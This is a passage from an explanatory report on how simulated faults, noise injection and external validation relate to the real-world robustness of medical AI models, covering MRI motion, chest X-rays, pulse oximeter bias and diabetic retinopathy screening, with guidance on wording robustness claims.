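Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Motion Artifact in MRI by Using a Perceptual Loss*, compared simulated and real motion as training data. When staff at Changhai Hospital in Shanghai noticed motion in a brain scan, they scanned the patient again within 30 minutes, which gave real pairs of faulty and clean scans. The researchers trained one network only on simulated pairs and another of the same design only on real pairs. They tested both on 160 real pairs from Changhai and 165 from 411 Hospital, also in Shanghai.

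The table shows how closely the corrected scans matched the clean ones. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures pixel-by-pixel error in decibels, and a higher value means less error.

| Training data | SSIM, Changhai | SSIM, 411 | PSNR, Changhai | PSNR, 411 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (uncorrected scans) | 0.562 | 0.620 | 18.7 | 21.0 |
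| Simulated motion | 0.569 | 0.624 | 18.6 | 21.4 |
| Real motion | 0.589 | 0.642 | 19.8 | 20.9 |
| Both | 0.613 | 0.663 | 18.6 | 20.4 |

Training on simulated motion improved SSIM about a quarter as much as training on real motion at Changhai, and less than a fifth as much at 411 Hospital, where the gain was not statistically significant. Training on both gave the best SSIM. The PSNR results are less consistent. At 411 Hospital, the network trained on simulated motion had the best PSNR, and the one trained on both had the worst. The evidence therefore favours training on real motion, but not on every measure.

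The simulator was also fairly crude. It added random phase noise to k-space and removed some of the data, whereas a real shift of the head changes the phase in a regular pattern. A better simulator might have narrowed the gap. The training sets probably differed in size, since the researchers had 784 simulated pairs and only 176 real ones for training and validation. If the networks used all of them, training on real data gave better results with far fewer examples.

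Safari, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Artifact-Aware Self-Supervised Representation Learning for 3D Brain MRI Motion Artifact Reduction*, report that a network trained on pairs with simulated motion made real scans worse when tested on MR-ART. They also tested their own method, SSRL-MAR, which learns both to produce and to remove motion artifacts and does not need a clean and a faulty scan of the same person. The table shows PSNR in decibels.

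| Correction | Simulated motion | Real, milder | Real, more severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.87 | 26.01 | 24.50 |
| Network trained on simulated pairs | 24.56 | 25.05 | 24.09 |
| Same network, trained further on real pairs | – | 27.37 | 26.36 |
| SSRL-MAR, trained on simulated motion | 23.81 | 25.59 | 24.72 |
| SSRL-MAR, adapted to real faulty scans | – | 26.90 | 26.11 |

The network trained on simulated pairs raised the PSNR of simulated scans by 2.7 decibels but lowered that of real ones. SSIM and the normalised error also got slightly worse on real scans with milder motion, but they improved slightly on those with more severe motion, so the harm there is less certain. After further training on real pairs, the network raised the PSNR of real scans at both levels of motion.

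Safari and colleagues suggest that the network had fitted the simulated artifacts too closely. The simulated motion was probably also too strong, since the uncorrected simulated scans had a PSNR of 21.87, well below that of either set of real scans. A network trained on it may have learned to make larger corrections than milder motion needed.

These results also show that the method that does better on simulated scans can do worse on real ones. On simulated scans, the network trained on pairs beat SSRL-MAR by 0.75 decibels. On real scans, SSRL-MAR was better by 0.54 and 0.63, even before it was adapted to real motion.

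Adapting SSRL-MAR required only real faulty scans, without clean scans of the same people, and brought it within half a decibel of the network trained on real pairs. Guo and colleagues also used unpaired scans. They trained a separate network to distinguish 428 scans with real motion from 428 without, and used it to guide the correction. This raised SSIM from 0.613 to 0.664 at Changhai and from 0.663 to 0.680 at 411 Hospital. Hospitals have many unpaired scans, so developers can train on real faults even when pairs are scarce.

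### Recognising faults in hospital scans

Simulated faults can help train networks to detect problems in scans as well as to correct motion. In *Automated MRI Quality Assessment of Brain T1-weighted MRI in Clinical Data Warehouses*, Loizillon, Bottani and colleagues (2024) trained networks to recognise motion, noise and poor contrast in brain scans. They trained the networks first on research scans with simulated faults, then adjusted the last layers using 3,660 real scans from hospitals in the Paris area. The table shows balanced accuracy on 61 research scans with simulated faults and on 385 real hospital scans, where guessing would give 50%.

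| Fault | Simulated faults | Real faults | Real faults, without simulated training | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe motion | 100% | 82.5% | 73.8% | 86.2% |
| Severe noise | 97.8% | 87.4% | 86.0% | 91.0% |
| Severely poor contrast | 97.6% | 90.6% | 84.9% | 87.9% |
| Moderate motion | 99.5% | 64.4% | 58.3% | 73.2% |
| Moderate noise | 87.4% | 88.4% | 84.7% | 87.2% |
| Moderately poor contrast | 90.2% | 74.1% | 67.9% | 84.9% |

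(For severe noise in real scans, the researchers tested for any noise at all, because only 16 scans in the whole collection had severe noise.)

The detector for moderate motion was almost perfect on simulated faults but not much better than guessing on real ones, even after training on thousands of hospital scans. Part of the drop comes from the labels. Labels for simulated faults are exact because software added the faults, but people often disagree about moderate motion in real scans. Individual raters' balanced accuracy against the agreed label averaged only 73.2%, so no detector could be expected to score 99.5% against such labels.

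Training on simulated faults still improved the detection of every kind of real fault, by 1.5 to 8.7 percentage points. A simulator can therefore be good enough for training even when scores on the faults it simulates greatly overstate performance in hospitals.

Segmentation models, which outline organs or tissues, are harder to test on real faults because somebody has to draw the correct outline on a blurred image. *Generative adversarial network for segmentation of motion affected neonatal brain MRI* (2019) describes a network trained with simulated motion to outline eight types of tissue in newborns' brains. The researchers applied it to 40 scans with real motion, which another network had first corrected. Only motion-free scans had manual outlines, so the researchers had to judge the results by eye.

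A paired design avoids this problem because the still scan supplies the correct outline. Safari and colleagues used MR-ART this way for 20 people, measuring brain structures with standard software before and after SSRL-MAR corrected the scans. With milder motion, the average error in the volume of the third ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the brain, fell from 4.2% to 1.2%. The errors varied widely between people, and the improvements were smaller and less consistent with more severe motion. For a diagnostic model, the still scan or another reliable test could likewise supply the diagnosis.

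### A comparison for sensors

A recent experiment outside medicine compared artificial noise with real obstructions to a radar sensor. In *Efficient material selection for training occluded mmWave radar-based gesture recognisers*, Attygalle, Leiva and colleagues (2026) placed a small radar sensor behind 73 everyday materials, such as fabrics, plastics and wood. A robot performed six gestures 40 times with each material, so the movements hardly varied. A blanket could similarly obstruct a bedside radar that measures breathing.

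The researchers trained two kinds of network on the same number of recordings, made either with the sensor uncovered or through all 73 materials. When tested on recordings made through the materials, the networks trained without them were 66.8% and 65.8% accurate, and those trained with them were 96.8% and 91.6% accurate. Adding Gaussian noise to the uncovered recordings did not improve one kind of network. It significantly improved the other, but that network still did worse than when trained with real materials. More elaborate methods, including a network that learned to imitate the materials, also fell short of training with the real ones.

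Developers may need only a few real conditions for training. Training on 14 materials, chosen to range from ones that block most of the signal to ones that block little, gave accuracies of 95.8% and 91.2%. This suggests that developers of a hospital sensor could record a modest number of real faults, from mild to severe, instead of trying to collect every possible fault.

Some medical sensor studies provide part of what such a comparison needs. Khunte and colleagues tested their models with noise recorded from a device, but added it to hospital ECGs by computer. This tests whether the noise was realistic, but not whether a loose electrode also changes the heartbeat signal itself. *In Shift and In Variance* has real paired data for motion sensors, because the same people wore them with and without guidance. Developers could use software to rotate the recordings from correctly worn sensors,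 then check whether a model makes the same mistakes on them as on those made without guidance.

### What research on photographs found

Computer vision researchers had disagreed about whether simulated faults predict real performance several years before most of these medical studies. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. They wanted to separate robustness from general accuracy, because a model that does better on ordinary photographs usually does better on unusual ones too. They therefore defined effective robustness as

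*ρ* = *A*₂ − *β*(*A*₁),

where *A*₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test, *A*₂ is its accuracy on the changed test, and *β*(*A*₁) is the accuracy on the changed test that an ordinary model with the same *A*₁ would have. If ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test score 70% on the changed one, a model that scores 80% and 73% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

Taori and colleagues found little or no transfer from simulated changes to natural ones. Effective robustness to simulated corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in much the same way as the original test set. Some corruptions, such as Gaussian blur, predicted performance on natural changes better than others, but training on blur produced little effective robustness to the new photographs.

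Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They collected 1,000 photographs with real blur and found that every method that helped with simulated corruptions also helped with these. The combination of AugMix and DeepAugment had the lowest error, and it also did best in the tests by Mintun and colleagues.

The same study found that these methods barely helped when the country changed. A network trained to classify North American shopfronts had an error of 27.2% on similar pictures and 56.7% on shopfronts in France. The best training method lowered the French error only to 55.4%. French shops have different architecture and signs, which none of the training methods imitated.

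The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The ImageNetV2 photographs are not especially noisy or blurred, so the low correlation is weak evidence about whether simulated blur predicts performance on real blur. Hendrycks and colleagues compared simulated blur with real blur and found that the same methods tended to help with both. But their blurry photographs had no sharp versions and were not matched in severity to the simulated ones, so the results don't show whether both kinds of blur reduce accuracy by the same amount. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in MRI, where simulation could help compare methods but overstated how well they all performed.

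Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, asked which simulated corruptions best predict how much accuracy models lose on unaltered images. They grouped 40 corruptions into six categories, such as blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions, according to whether training on one corruption helped with another. They then built thousands of random tests and measured how well the loss of accuracy on each test predicted the loss on five sets of unaltered images.

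Predictions were better when the tests drew corruptions from more categories. Among tests with six corruptions, the average correlation was 0.668 when the corruptions came from two categories and 0.716 when they came from all six. With three corruptions from every category, the average correlation rose to 0.748, compared with 0.702 for ImageNet-C, the standard test. On ImageNetV2, however, ImageNet-C had the higher correlation, at 0.857 compared with 0.785.

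The correlation of 0.857 found by Laugros and colleagues and the 0.24 found by Taori and colleagues measure different things. Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy across 21 models. More accurate models may lose less under both kinds of change, which would raise the correlation. Taori and colleagues removed the effect of general accuracy before calculating theirs.

The blur finding is the most relevant to medical AI because it compares a simulated fault with the real version of the same fault. A developer can reasonably hope that training on realistic simulated motion will help with real motion. The shopfront result gives no reason to expect this training to help with different patients or hospital practices.

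### How to check a simulator

Before training a model on simulated faults, developers can check the simulator by comparing its output with recorded faults. The examples below are for bedside monitors and ECGs.

| Property | What to compare | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum | The power of the disturbance at each frequency | Simulated noise is equally strong at every frequency, but real electrode noise is strongest at low ones |
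| Duration | The full range of lengths, not just the average | Every simulated gap lasts ten minutes, but real gaps last from five seconds to two hours |
| Co-occurrence | Which channels fail together, and whether faults coincide with movement, transfers or deterioration | A simulated finger clip loses oxygen saturation but keeps reporting the pulse |
| Severity | The signal-to-noise ratio, the share of missing data or ratings by clinicians | The averages match, but the simulator never produces anything as bad as the worst real recordings |

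Loizillon and colleagues checked the severity of their simulated noise against real scans. They divided the average brightness of the brain's white matter by the variation in the empty air around the head. This ratio averaged 44 in real scans with moderate noise and about 25 in those with severe noise. They tried several simulation settings and kept the closest, which gave averages of 38 and 27. They found no reliable measure for motion, so they reused settings from their earlier work. The detectors' scores also dropped most between simulated and real faults for motion, although the raters' disagreement makes it hard to tell how much the settings mattered.

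The worst recordings can also drop out of a comparison. In their check, the software that located the white matter failed on seven of the 16 scans with severe noise, so the match for severe noise is based on the other nine. Developers should count such failures and look at those recordings separately.

A simulator can match all four properties and still leave recognisable traces. To check for them, developers can train a small classifier to tell simulated faults from real ones, then test it on new recordings. If it is right about half the time, it has found no difference. If it is nearly always right, developers should find out which differences it relies on. Both kinds of recording should come from the same people and equipment, or the classifier may learn to distinguish those instead of the faults.

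The last check is to compare the model's errors on real and simulated faults, using paired recordings if possible:

1. Set aside some patients whose recordings played no part in adjusting the simulator or training the model.
2. Run the model on each patient's clean recording, the same recording with a simulated fault, and the recording with the real fault. Keep the decision threshold the same.
3. Compare how much performance each kind of fault costs, separately for mild, moderate and severe faults.
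4. Count false alarms and missed cases separately. A model can lose five points on both kinds of fault but raise false alarms under simulated noise and miss sick patients under real noise.
5. Check whether the model fails on the same patients. If it does not, the simulator is probably testing a different weakness.
6. If the simulator will be used to choose between models, run several models and check that real faults rank them in the same order.

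In the tumour example, the model was right for 88 patients with simulated motion and 79 with real motion. Suppose it was right for 11 patients only with simulated motion and for 2 only with real motion. If both kinds of motion were equally hard for the model, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time, so the simulated motion is probably too easy. With only eight patients, as in PMoC3D, even a large difference in diagnostic accuracy could easily be due to chance.

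## Testing at other hospitals and in clinical use

A paired recording isolates one fault by keeping the patient and the equipment the same. External validation tests a model at a new hospital, where the patients, equipment and routines may all differ, so the results show how well the model performs there but rarely reveal why. They are still much more relevant than simulated tests to a hospital deciding whether to buy a model, and there is some evidence that noise injection can improve performance in external validation.

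### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Mai and Hall trained their classifier on only 509 X-rays, 245 showing COVID-19 and 264 showing other pneumonia. The X-rays came from two collections in one medical image network in the Valencia region of Spain. The internal test set contained 97 more X-rays from the same collections. The external test set contained 849, with COVID-19 cases from Arkansas and Germany and pneumonia cases from two other American collections.

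The researchers cropped each image to the chest and trained only the final layers of a network already trained on ordinary photographs. They trained one version of the model on unaltered X-rays and the other on X-rays with the study's four types of noise applied at random in every epoch. They trained each version with 31 random seeds, and the table shows the averages. The paper treats pneumonia as the positive class, so recall is the share of pneumonia cases the model recognised, and specificity is the share of COVID-19 cases it recognised.

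| Measure | Internal, no noise | Internal, noise | External, no noise | External, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC-ROC | 0.886 | 0.858 | 0.827 | 0.879 |
| Accuracy | 0.773 | 0.772 | 0.714 | 0.792 |
| Recall | 0.770 | 0.803 | 0.673 | 0.775 |
| Specificity | 0.778 | 0.725 | 0.825 | 0.837 |

On the external X-rays, the model trained with noise classified about 66 more of the 849 correctly than the model trained without it. This is better evidence than a matched test, because those images had no added noise. The noise may have covered up fine details that identify the Spanish collections, such as traces of image processing, forcing the network to rely on larger features. The study did not test that explanation. It also did not try any other augmentation, so random flips or contrast changes might have helped as much.

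The results also varied more from seed to seed after training with noise. The standard deviation of the AUC-ROC rose from 0.018 to 0.033 on the external test images and from 0.010 to 0.042 on the internal ones. A hospital that trains a single model could therefore get one that performs noticeably better or worse than the average. All 31 runs used the same test images, so the spread between seeds does not show how much the result would change with other patients or hospitals.

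### Why a smaller gap can mislead

Mai and Hall mainly aimed to reduce the gap between internal and external performance, which they define as the absolute difference between the two scores. For AUC-ROC, the gap fell from 0.060 to 0.021, and the external score went from below the internal score to above it. The absolute difference does not show this reversal or the loss of 0.028 on the internal test.

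Specificity shows the opposite problem. The external score rose slightly, from 0.825 to 0.837, but the gap grew from 0.046 to 0.112 because the internal score fell. By this measure, noise injection made specificity much less robust, although the model recognised slightly more COVID-19 cases at other hospitals. The gap in F1 score hardly changed (0.032 and 0.035), even though the external F1 score rose from 0.773 to 0.842. The paper's abstract lists both F1 and specificity among the measures whose gap improved, but its tables do not support this.

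A model that performs poorly everywhere would also have a small gap between its internal and external scores. Developers should therefore report both scores for both models, and judge the training mainly by the change in the external score. The internal scores show how much performance the home hospital would lose.

Mai and Hall repeated the experiment with training collections that had less in common. Each external test used the collections left out of training, so the test sets differ between rows.

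| Training data (COVID-19 / pneumonia) | Internal AUC-ROC, no noise → noise | External AUC-ROC, no noise → noise | External specificity, no noise → noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany / United States | 0.925 → 0.905 | 0.747 → 0.774 | 0.120 → 0.121 |
| Germany / Spain | 0.999 → 0.971 | 0.721 → 0.768 | 0.268 → 0.188 |
| Spain / United States | 0.895 → 0.790 | 0.661 → 0.713 | 0.455 → 0.452 |

Noise injection raised the external AUC-ROC every time, by 0.03 to 0.05, but it stayed far below the internal score. The gap between the two scores shrank most in the last row, by 0.156, but about two thirds of that reduction came from the model getting worse on the internal test.

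Specificity was even worse. The model trained on German and American X-rays labelled nearly every external case as other pneumonia, so it recognised only about one in eight COVID-19 cases, with or without noise. Its external accuracy was still about 72% because most of the test cases were other pneumonia.

The likely cause is that the model separated the diseases by recognising where each X-ray came from, since in every run all the COVID-19 images came from one collection and all the pneumonia images from another. An internal AUC-ROC of 0.999 from a few hundred images also suggests this. Two collections from the same Spanish network probably offered fewer such clues. The external test has the same weakness, because its images of the two diseases also came from different collections. A better design would use images of both diseases from every hospital, in training and in testing.

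### What differs between sites

Noise is only one of many differences between hospitals, and noise injection can do little about most of the others:

| Difference | Example | Can noise injection help? |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | A cheaper camera takes grainier pictures | Yes, if the simulation resembles the difference |
| Protocols | A clinic photographs the eye without drops to widen the pupil | Partly, for darker or blurrier images |
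| Staff | A new operator misplaces electrodes or skips a quality check | Partly, for the faults that result |
| Shortcuts | One hospital's X-rays carry a text label | Sometimes, if the noise hides the clue |
| Patients | Patients are older or have other illnesses | No |
| Prevalence | The disease is rarer | No |
| Labels | Doctors draw the line between mild disease and none differently | No |

Devices can differ greatly even within one programme. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* describes Thailand's national eye screening, where the cameras ranged from 2 to 18 megapixels. Developers can imitate this variation by shrinking and blurring images from the better cameras, but they have no similar way to imitate a different population. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of eye-screening systems in use, describes a model trained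 on images from a Chinese population and used in Australia, where its false-positive rate was higher among Aboriginal patients than among other Australians.

Noise is better at removing shortcuts that rely on small clues than those that rely on large ones. Gaussian noise can hide a faint compression pattern, but a large letter in the corner of an X-ray stays legible. Cropping the image, as Mai and Hall did, removes such a letter more reliably.

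A model's alarms are less often correct where the disease is rarer, even if the model works equally well everywhere. Suppose a model detects 90% of patients with a disease and correctly clears 90% of those without it. If 30% of a hospital's patients have the disease, 79% of the model's alarms are correct, compared with only 32% if 5% have it. Training on altered images cannot remove this effect of prevalence, though a hospital can choose a different decision threshold.

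Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes this kind of local adjustment. The researchers ran a model at 12 screening sites in London without letting it affect care. They checked for distribution shift, monitored how many women the model would have called back, and adjusted its threshold during the study. A silent trial like this also lets a hospital test the model on real local faults before anyone relies on it.

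### Errors in one direction

Most of the noise that developers add is as likely to push a reading up as down, but some devices make errors that mostly go one way, and more so for certain patients. The best-documented case is the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* used experiments on live pigs to show that these errors occur because pigment in the skin makes the device's red-light signal respond less to changes in oxygen.

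*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five fingertip oximeter models on 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units. The National Health Service had given these models to COVID-19 patients to use at home. The study measured each patient's skin tone with a spectrophotometer, instead of relying on ethnicity, and compared 11,018 oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken at the same time.

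Readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on darker skin than on lighter skin, depending on the model. Even this difference had a large effect near the thresholds for seeking help. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, 1.2–26.9% of readings on lighter skin and 7.6–62.2% of readings on darker skin were above 94%. False alarms were less common on darker skin.

An average can hide differences between patient groups. In an analysis of another dataset, *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) found acceptable average agreement between oximeters and blood samples. But the oximeters read 90% or more while the true oxygen saturation was below 90% in 6.6% of observations on light skin and 18.9% on dark skin.

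Training with random noise would not correct a consistent error, because it teaches a model to average errors out. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 91%, the alarm sounds at 92% or below, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the oximeter is unbiased, 31% of single readings fail to trigger the alarm, and averaging 16 independent readings reduces this to about 2%. If the oximeter also reads 1.5 points too high, 60% of single readings fail to trigger the alarm, and averaging raises this to 84% because the average settles at 92.5%, above the threshold.

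Developers could simulate the upward error by raising some of the training readings. But a model that receives only the oximeter reading cannot identify which patients' readings are too high, so it can at best apply the same compromise correction to every patient. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) found that correcting each group's average error still leaves differences in detection, because the spread of the errors also differs between racial groups.

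External validation can also miss oximeter errors. If another hospital uses similar oximeters and defines low oxygen by their readings, the same error affects both the model's input and the label. Detecting it requires an independent measurement, such as one from a blood sample.

### Generated images for triage robots

Developers who have very few real images sometimes generate new ones instead of altering those they have. Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* for robots that look for injuries after a disaster. Their classifiers had to recognise severe bleeding and injuries to the head, torso, arms and legs. The dataset had 362 images of 211 actors and medical mannequins with make-up wounds.

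Four hours of preparation and photography usually produced only 8 to 16 usable real images, whereas each generator that the team ran itself could make at least 2,000 images per class in under 48 hours of computing on one graphics processor. The researchers used each of several generators to expand the training set to 2,000 images per class. For comparison, they did the same with AugMix, which overlays altered copies of an image and did well in the tests on photographs. They kept each subject's images entirely in either the training set or the test set, and tested only on real images.

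No generator beat AugMix consistently across the five tasks. Images from an OpenAI model gave the best result for severe bleeding, with an average recall across classes of 82.5%. For torso injuries, the same generator gave 47.0%, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers suspect that its images of bleeding were exaggerated and therefore easy to learn from. They also found no consistent winner when they trained a different kind of network.

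They also hand-picked about 50 of the best images from each of five generators and tested classifiers trained on real images with AugMix on them. Recall was 11–45% higher on the generated images than on comparable real ones. Many of the generated images lacked the dirt, bad lighting and awkward camera angles of the real scenes. A developer who used them as a test set would overestimate the model's performance, as with simulated motion in MRI.

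Even the real images were cleaner than those a robot would capture. The researchers started with 566 and removed those with ambiguous labels or poor quality, and nobody pictured was injured. Each validation set contained 30% of the subjects, only about 63 people or mannequins. Zhang and colleagues warn that an improvement on held-out images may not make a model more robust in use. They suggest that a generator that deliberately adds blur, obstructions and lighting changes might do better, which would make the method similar to noise injection.

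### Eye screening in Thai and Danish clinics

Some of the most detailed evidence about poor inputs in clinical use comes from screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that were using a Google system. They found that the image quality the system required conflicted with what clinics with limited resources could achieve.

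MIT Technology Review's report on the study, *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, describes a system that identified the disease with more than 90% accuracy in the laboratory but rejected more than a fifth of the images in the clinics. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. They had to send patients with rejected images to a specialist elsewhere on another day, sometimes when they could see no sign of disease themselves. Slow internet connections caused further delays, which adding noise to the training data could not have reduced. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*.

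These results are several years old, and the system did well in a larger study. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the images, with almost the same specificity. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure combines disease, poor vision and ungradable images, so it does not show how often image quality was the reason.

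In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026) report the opposite failure, software that could mark an image as too poor to use but never did. Staff at 10 Danish general practices photographed patients' eyes during diabetes appointments, and an eye clinic then examined 183 of the patients again. Two human quality checkers judged 18.6% of the images ungradable.

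Some staff had relied on the software to catch bad images. The camera also showed each photograph for only two seconds, and staff had to reopen it for a closer look. The software is an older design that counts red spots on the retina, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate current systems are. But a newer model could fail in the same way if nobody tests its quality check.

The study's counts suggest that the software tended to report poor images as healthy. It flagged only 4 of the 62 in the analysis as diseased (6%), compared with 15% of the other images, and it caught two of the four diseased eyes among the 62. A blurred photograph shows few red spots, so software that looks for them will tend to report a healthy eye. The numbers are small, but this kind of error is dangerous because it falsely reassures patients who have the disease.

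### Rejecting poor inputs

A system can reject a poor recording instead of interpreting it. *Design and Validation of a Responsible Artificial Intelligence-based System* (2025) describes eye-screening software that first checks the quality of each photograph and, if it is poor, requests another or refers the patient directly. When a fault has removed the evidence of disease, no training can restore it, so rejecting the recording is safer than guessing. Rejection also has a drawback, as the Thai clinics found.

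Leaving rejected images out of the results makes a system look better than it is. Krogh and colleagues calculated accuracy with and without the 62 ungradable images, and their counts allow two more calculations. In the table, each image counts as one eye.

| What happens to the 62 poor images | Diseased eyes found | Healthy eyes flagged or referred |
|---|---|---|
| The software grades them | 14 of 19 (74%) | 31 of 317 (10%) |
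| The analysis leaves them out | 12 of 15 (80%) | 29 of 259 (11%) |
| The clinic rejects them and does nothing more | 12 of 19 (63%) | 29 of 317 (9%) |
| The clinic refers them all to a specialist | 16 of 19 (84%) | 87 of 317 (27%) |

The last row assumes that the specialist finds the disease. If a paper reported only the 80%, the clinic could be missing more than a third of diseased eyes or referring more than a quarter of healthy ones. Leaving the images out also left 20 of the 183 patients without any result. Readers therefore need to know the accuracy on accepted inputs, the share of inputs rejected, and what happened to the patients whose inputs were rejected.

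Many studies leave ungradable images out of their results. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review of screening in poorer countries in which about 31 studies did so. Among the deployed systems in *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, the share of ungradable images ranged from 3% to 24%. In another study that paper covers, the software rejected 36% of images, while the ophthalmologist rejected 16%.

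Quality checks also need testing against human judgement. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested software at a community health centre in India. Human graders found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, and the software flagged 4 of them. Twenty-one of the 50 had cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye, and the software flagged none of those.

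Images are not rejected at random, so a rejected input, like a gap in monitor data, may itself provide information about the patient. Turning down the lights and taking another photograph may fix a dark image, but it cannot clear a lens clouded by a cataract. In the Danish study, patients with ungradable images were about three years older than average.

Noise injection works well alongside a quality check that rejects unusable inputs. Training on mild faults can reduce the number of inputs the system has to reject, and the check can catch those too poor for even a specialist to make a diagnosis. To choose the rejection threshold, developers can plot accuracy on accepted inputs against the share rejected, using real recordings from the clinic. If noise injection has helped, the model will reach the same accuracy as one trained without it while rejecting fewer recordings.

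### How many faulty recordings a field test needs

Real faults are often rare, so even a large field test may contain few of them. If 2% of recordings have a fault, 1,000 recordings will include about 20 faulty ones. Suppose the model is right for 16 of the 20, or 80%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 56% to 94%, so the fault might reduce the model's accuracy to little better than a coin toss, or it might barely affect it.

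Narrowing the interval to about 5 points on either side of 80% would take around 250 faulty recordings, which means collecting more than 12,000 recordings in total. If several come from the same patient, the test needs more, because recordings from one person provide less information than recordings from different people.

Comparing two models on 20 faulty recordings is just as difficult. Suppose a model trained on clean data gets 13 right, and one trained with noise gets the same 13 right plus three more. If the two were equally good, all three disagreements would favour the same model by chance one time in four.

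Sensitivity is harder to measure than accuracy because it depends only on patients who have the disease. If 10% of patients are ill and faults are equally common in everyone, only about two of the 20 faulty recordings will come from ill patients. In the Danish study, only four of the 62 poor images showed diseased eyes. Even after the researchers excluded the poor images, the interval around the 80% sensitivity ran from 52% to 96%.

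Hospitals can get more from the same effort by deliberately collecting faulty recordings. They can save every recording that staff repeat or the system rejects, over several months and at several sites, and confirm each patient's diagnosis from a later good recording or another test. Developers can then test any number of models on the collection. Because it contains only faulty recordings, they should use an ordinary series of patients to estimate how often each fault occurs.

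## Writing and judging a robustness claim

A useful robustness claim specifies a performance measure, a kind of fault, its severity and the patients on whom the developers tested the model. "The model is robust to noise" could describe a model that passed one test with mild Gaussian noise or one that has worked for a year in ten hospitals.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

The table gives the strongest sentence that each kind of evidence can support, assuming good results.

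| Evidence | Strongest sentence it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Clean test | "The model was right for 96% of unaltered recordings from this hospital." | "The model is reliable." |
| Matched test | "Accuracy held under the simulated noise used in training." | "The model tolerates noise." |
| Unseen-fault test | "Accuracy also held under simulated electrode motion, which we left out of training." | "The model handles unfamiliar faults." |
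| Real faults | "Accuracy held on recordings that patient movement had degraded." | "The model works on poor recordings." |
| Other sites | "Performance held at three hospitals that supplied no training data." | "The model works at any hospital." |
| Clinical use | "Performance held during six months of use at these sites." | "The model is safe to use anywhere." |

Developers who claim that a model's performance "held" should state the largest loss they would accept, such as three points of sensitivity. They should decide this limit before the test and name every fault that causes a larger loss.

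Evidence from lower in the table doesn't replace evidence from higher up. A model can do well at three other hospitals without receiving an ECG recorded with a loose electrode, because staff there repeat such recordings. A hospital that wants to use the model in ambulances would still need to test it on such ECGs.

None of these sentences is a claim that noise injection caused the result. To make that claim, developers also need a comparison model trained without injected noise, as Mai and Hall had for their chest X-rays. Without one, they can report only that accuracy held.

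Many developers of large models have little evidence of robustness to report. In the survey of biomedical foundation models by Xian and colleagues, nearly a third of the models had no robustness test, and the most common evidence was consistent results across several datasets. Such results support the claim that a model scored similarly on those datasets, but they don't show which faults it can handle.

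Writers could also model their claims on the robustness specifications that Xian and colleagues propose, because these include limits. Their example for a pharmacy chatbot covers conversations of up to 12 turns about primary care medication, and the chatbot refuses requests for prescription drugs. A claim about an ECG model could similarly state the maximum noise the model accepts in a recording.

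### Correcting the 15% claim

The hypothetical triage paper reported that its researchers altered 15% of the training records, measured 94% accuracy on altered test records and concluded that the model was robust. To judge that conclusion, a reader would still need to know:

- how the 15% divides among random noise, weather and sensor failures, and among the levels of urgency
- how severe each fault was, and what real fault it imitates
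- whether the researchers divided the patients before altering the records, and whether the same software altered the training and test records
- the model's accuracy on unaltered records, and both scores for a model trained without alterations
- the results for each fault and each level of urgency, with confidence intervals
- whether anyone tested the model on real faults, at another hospital or in use
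- what the system does with a record that is too poor to interpret

An average of 94% could hide a serious weakness. If the three faults are equally common in the test set, it could come from accuracies of 99% under noise, 99% under weather and 84% under sensor failures. Most of the errors might also place urgent patients in a less urgent group, which is more dangerous than the reverse.

With the evidence they have, the researchers could write:

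> We altered 15% of the training records with random noise, simulated weather or simulated sensor failures. The model assigned the correct urgency to 94% of altered test records. We did not measure whether training on altered records helped, and we did not test the model on real faults or at other hospitals.

The word "robust" has gone, because the researchers have no clean score to compare with the 94%. They could get one by running the same model on the unaltered test records. Training a second model on clean data and testing it on both sets would complete the four scores. Suppose the second model scores 97% on clean records and 88% on altered ones, while the first scores 96% and 94%. If the same software altered the training and test records, the researchers could then write:

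> Training on simulated faults raised accuracy on the same kinds of simulated fault from 88% to 94% and lowered accuracy on unaltered records from 97% to 96%.

This claim is modest, but a hospital that knows how often such faults occur there can use it to work out whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

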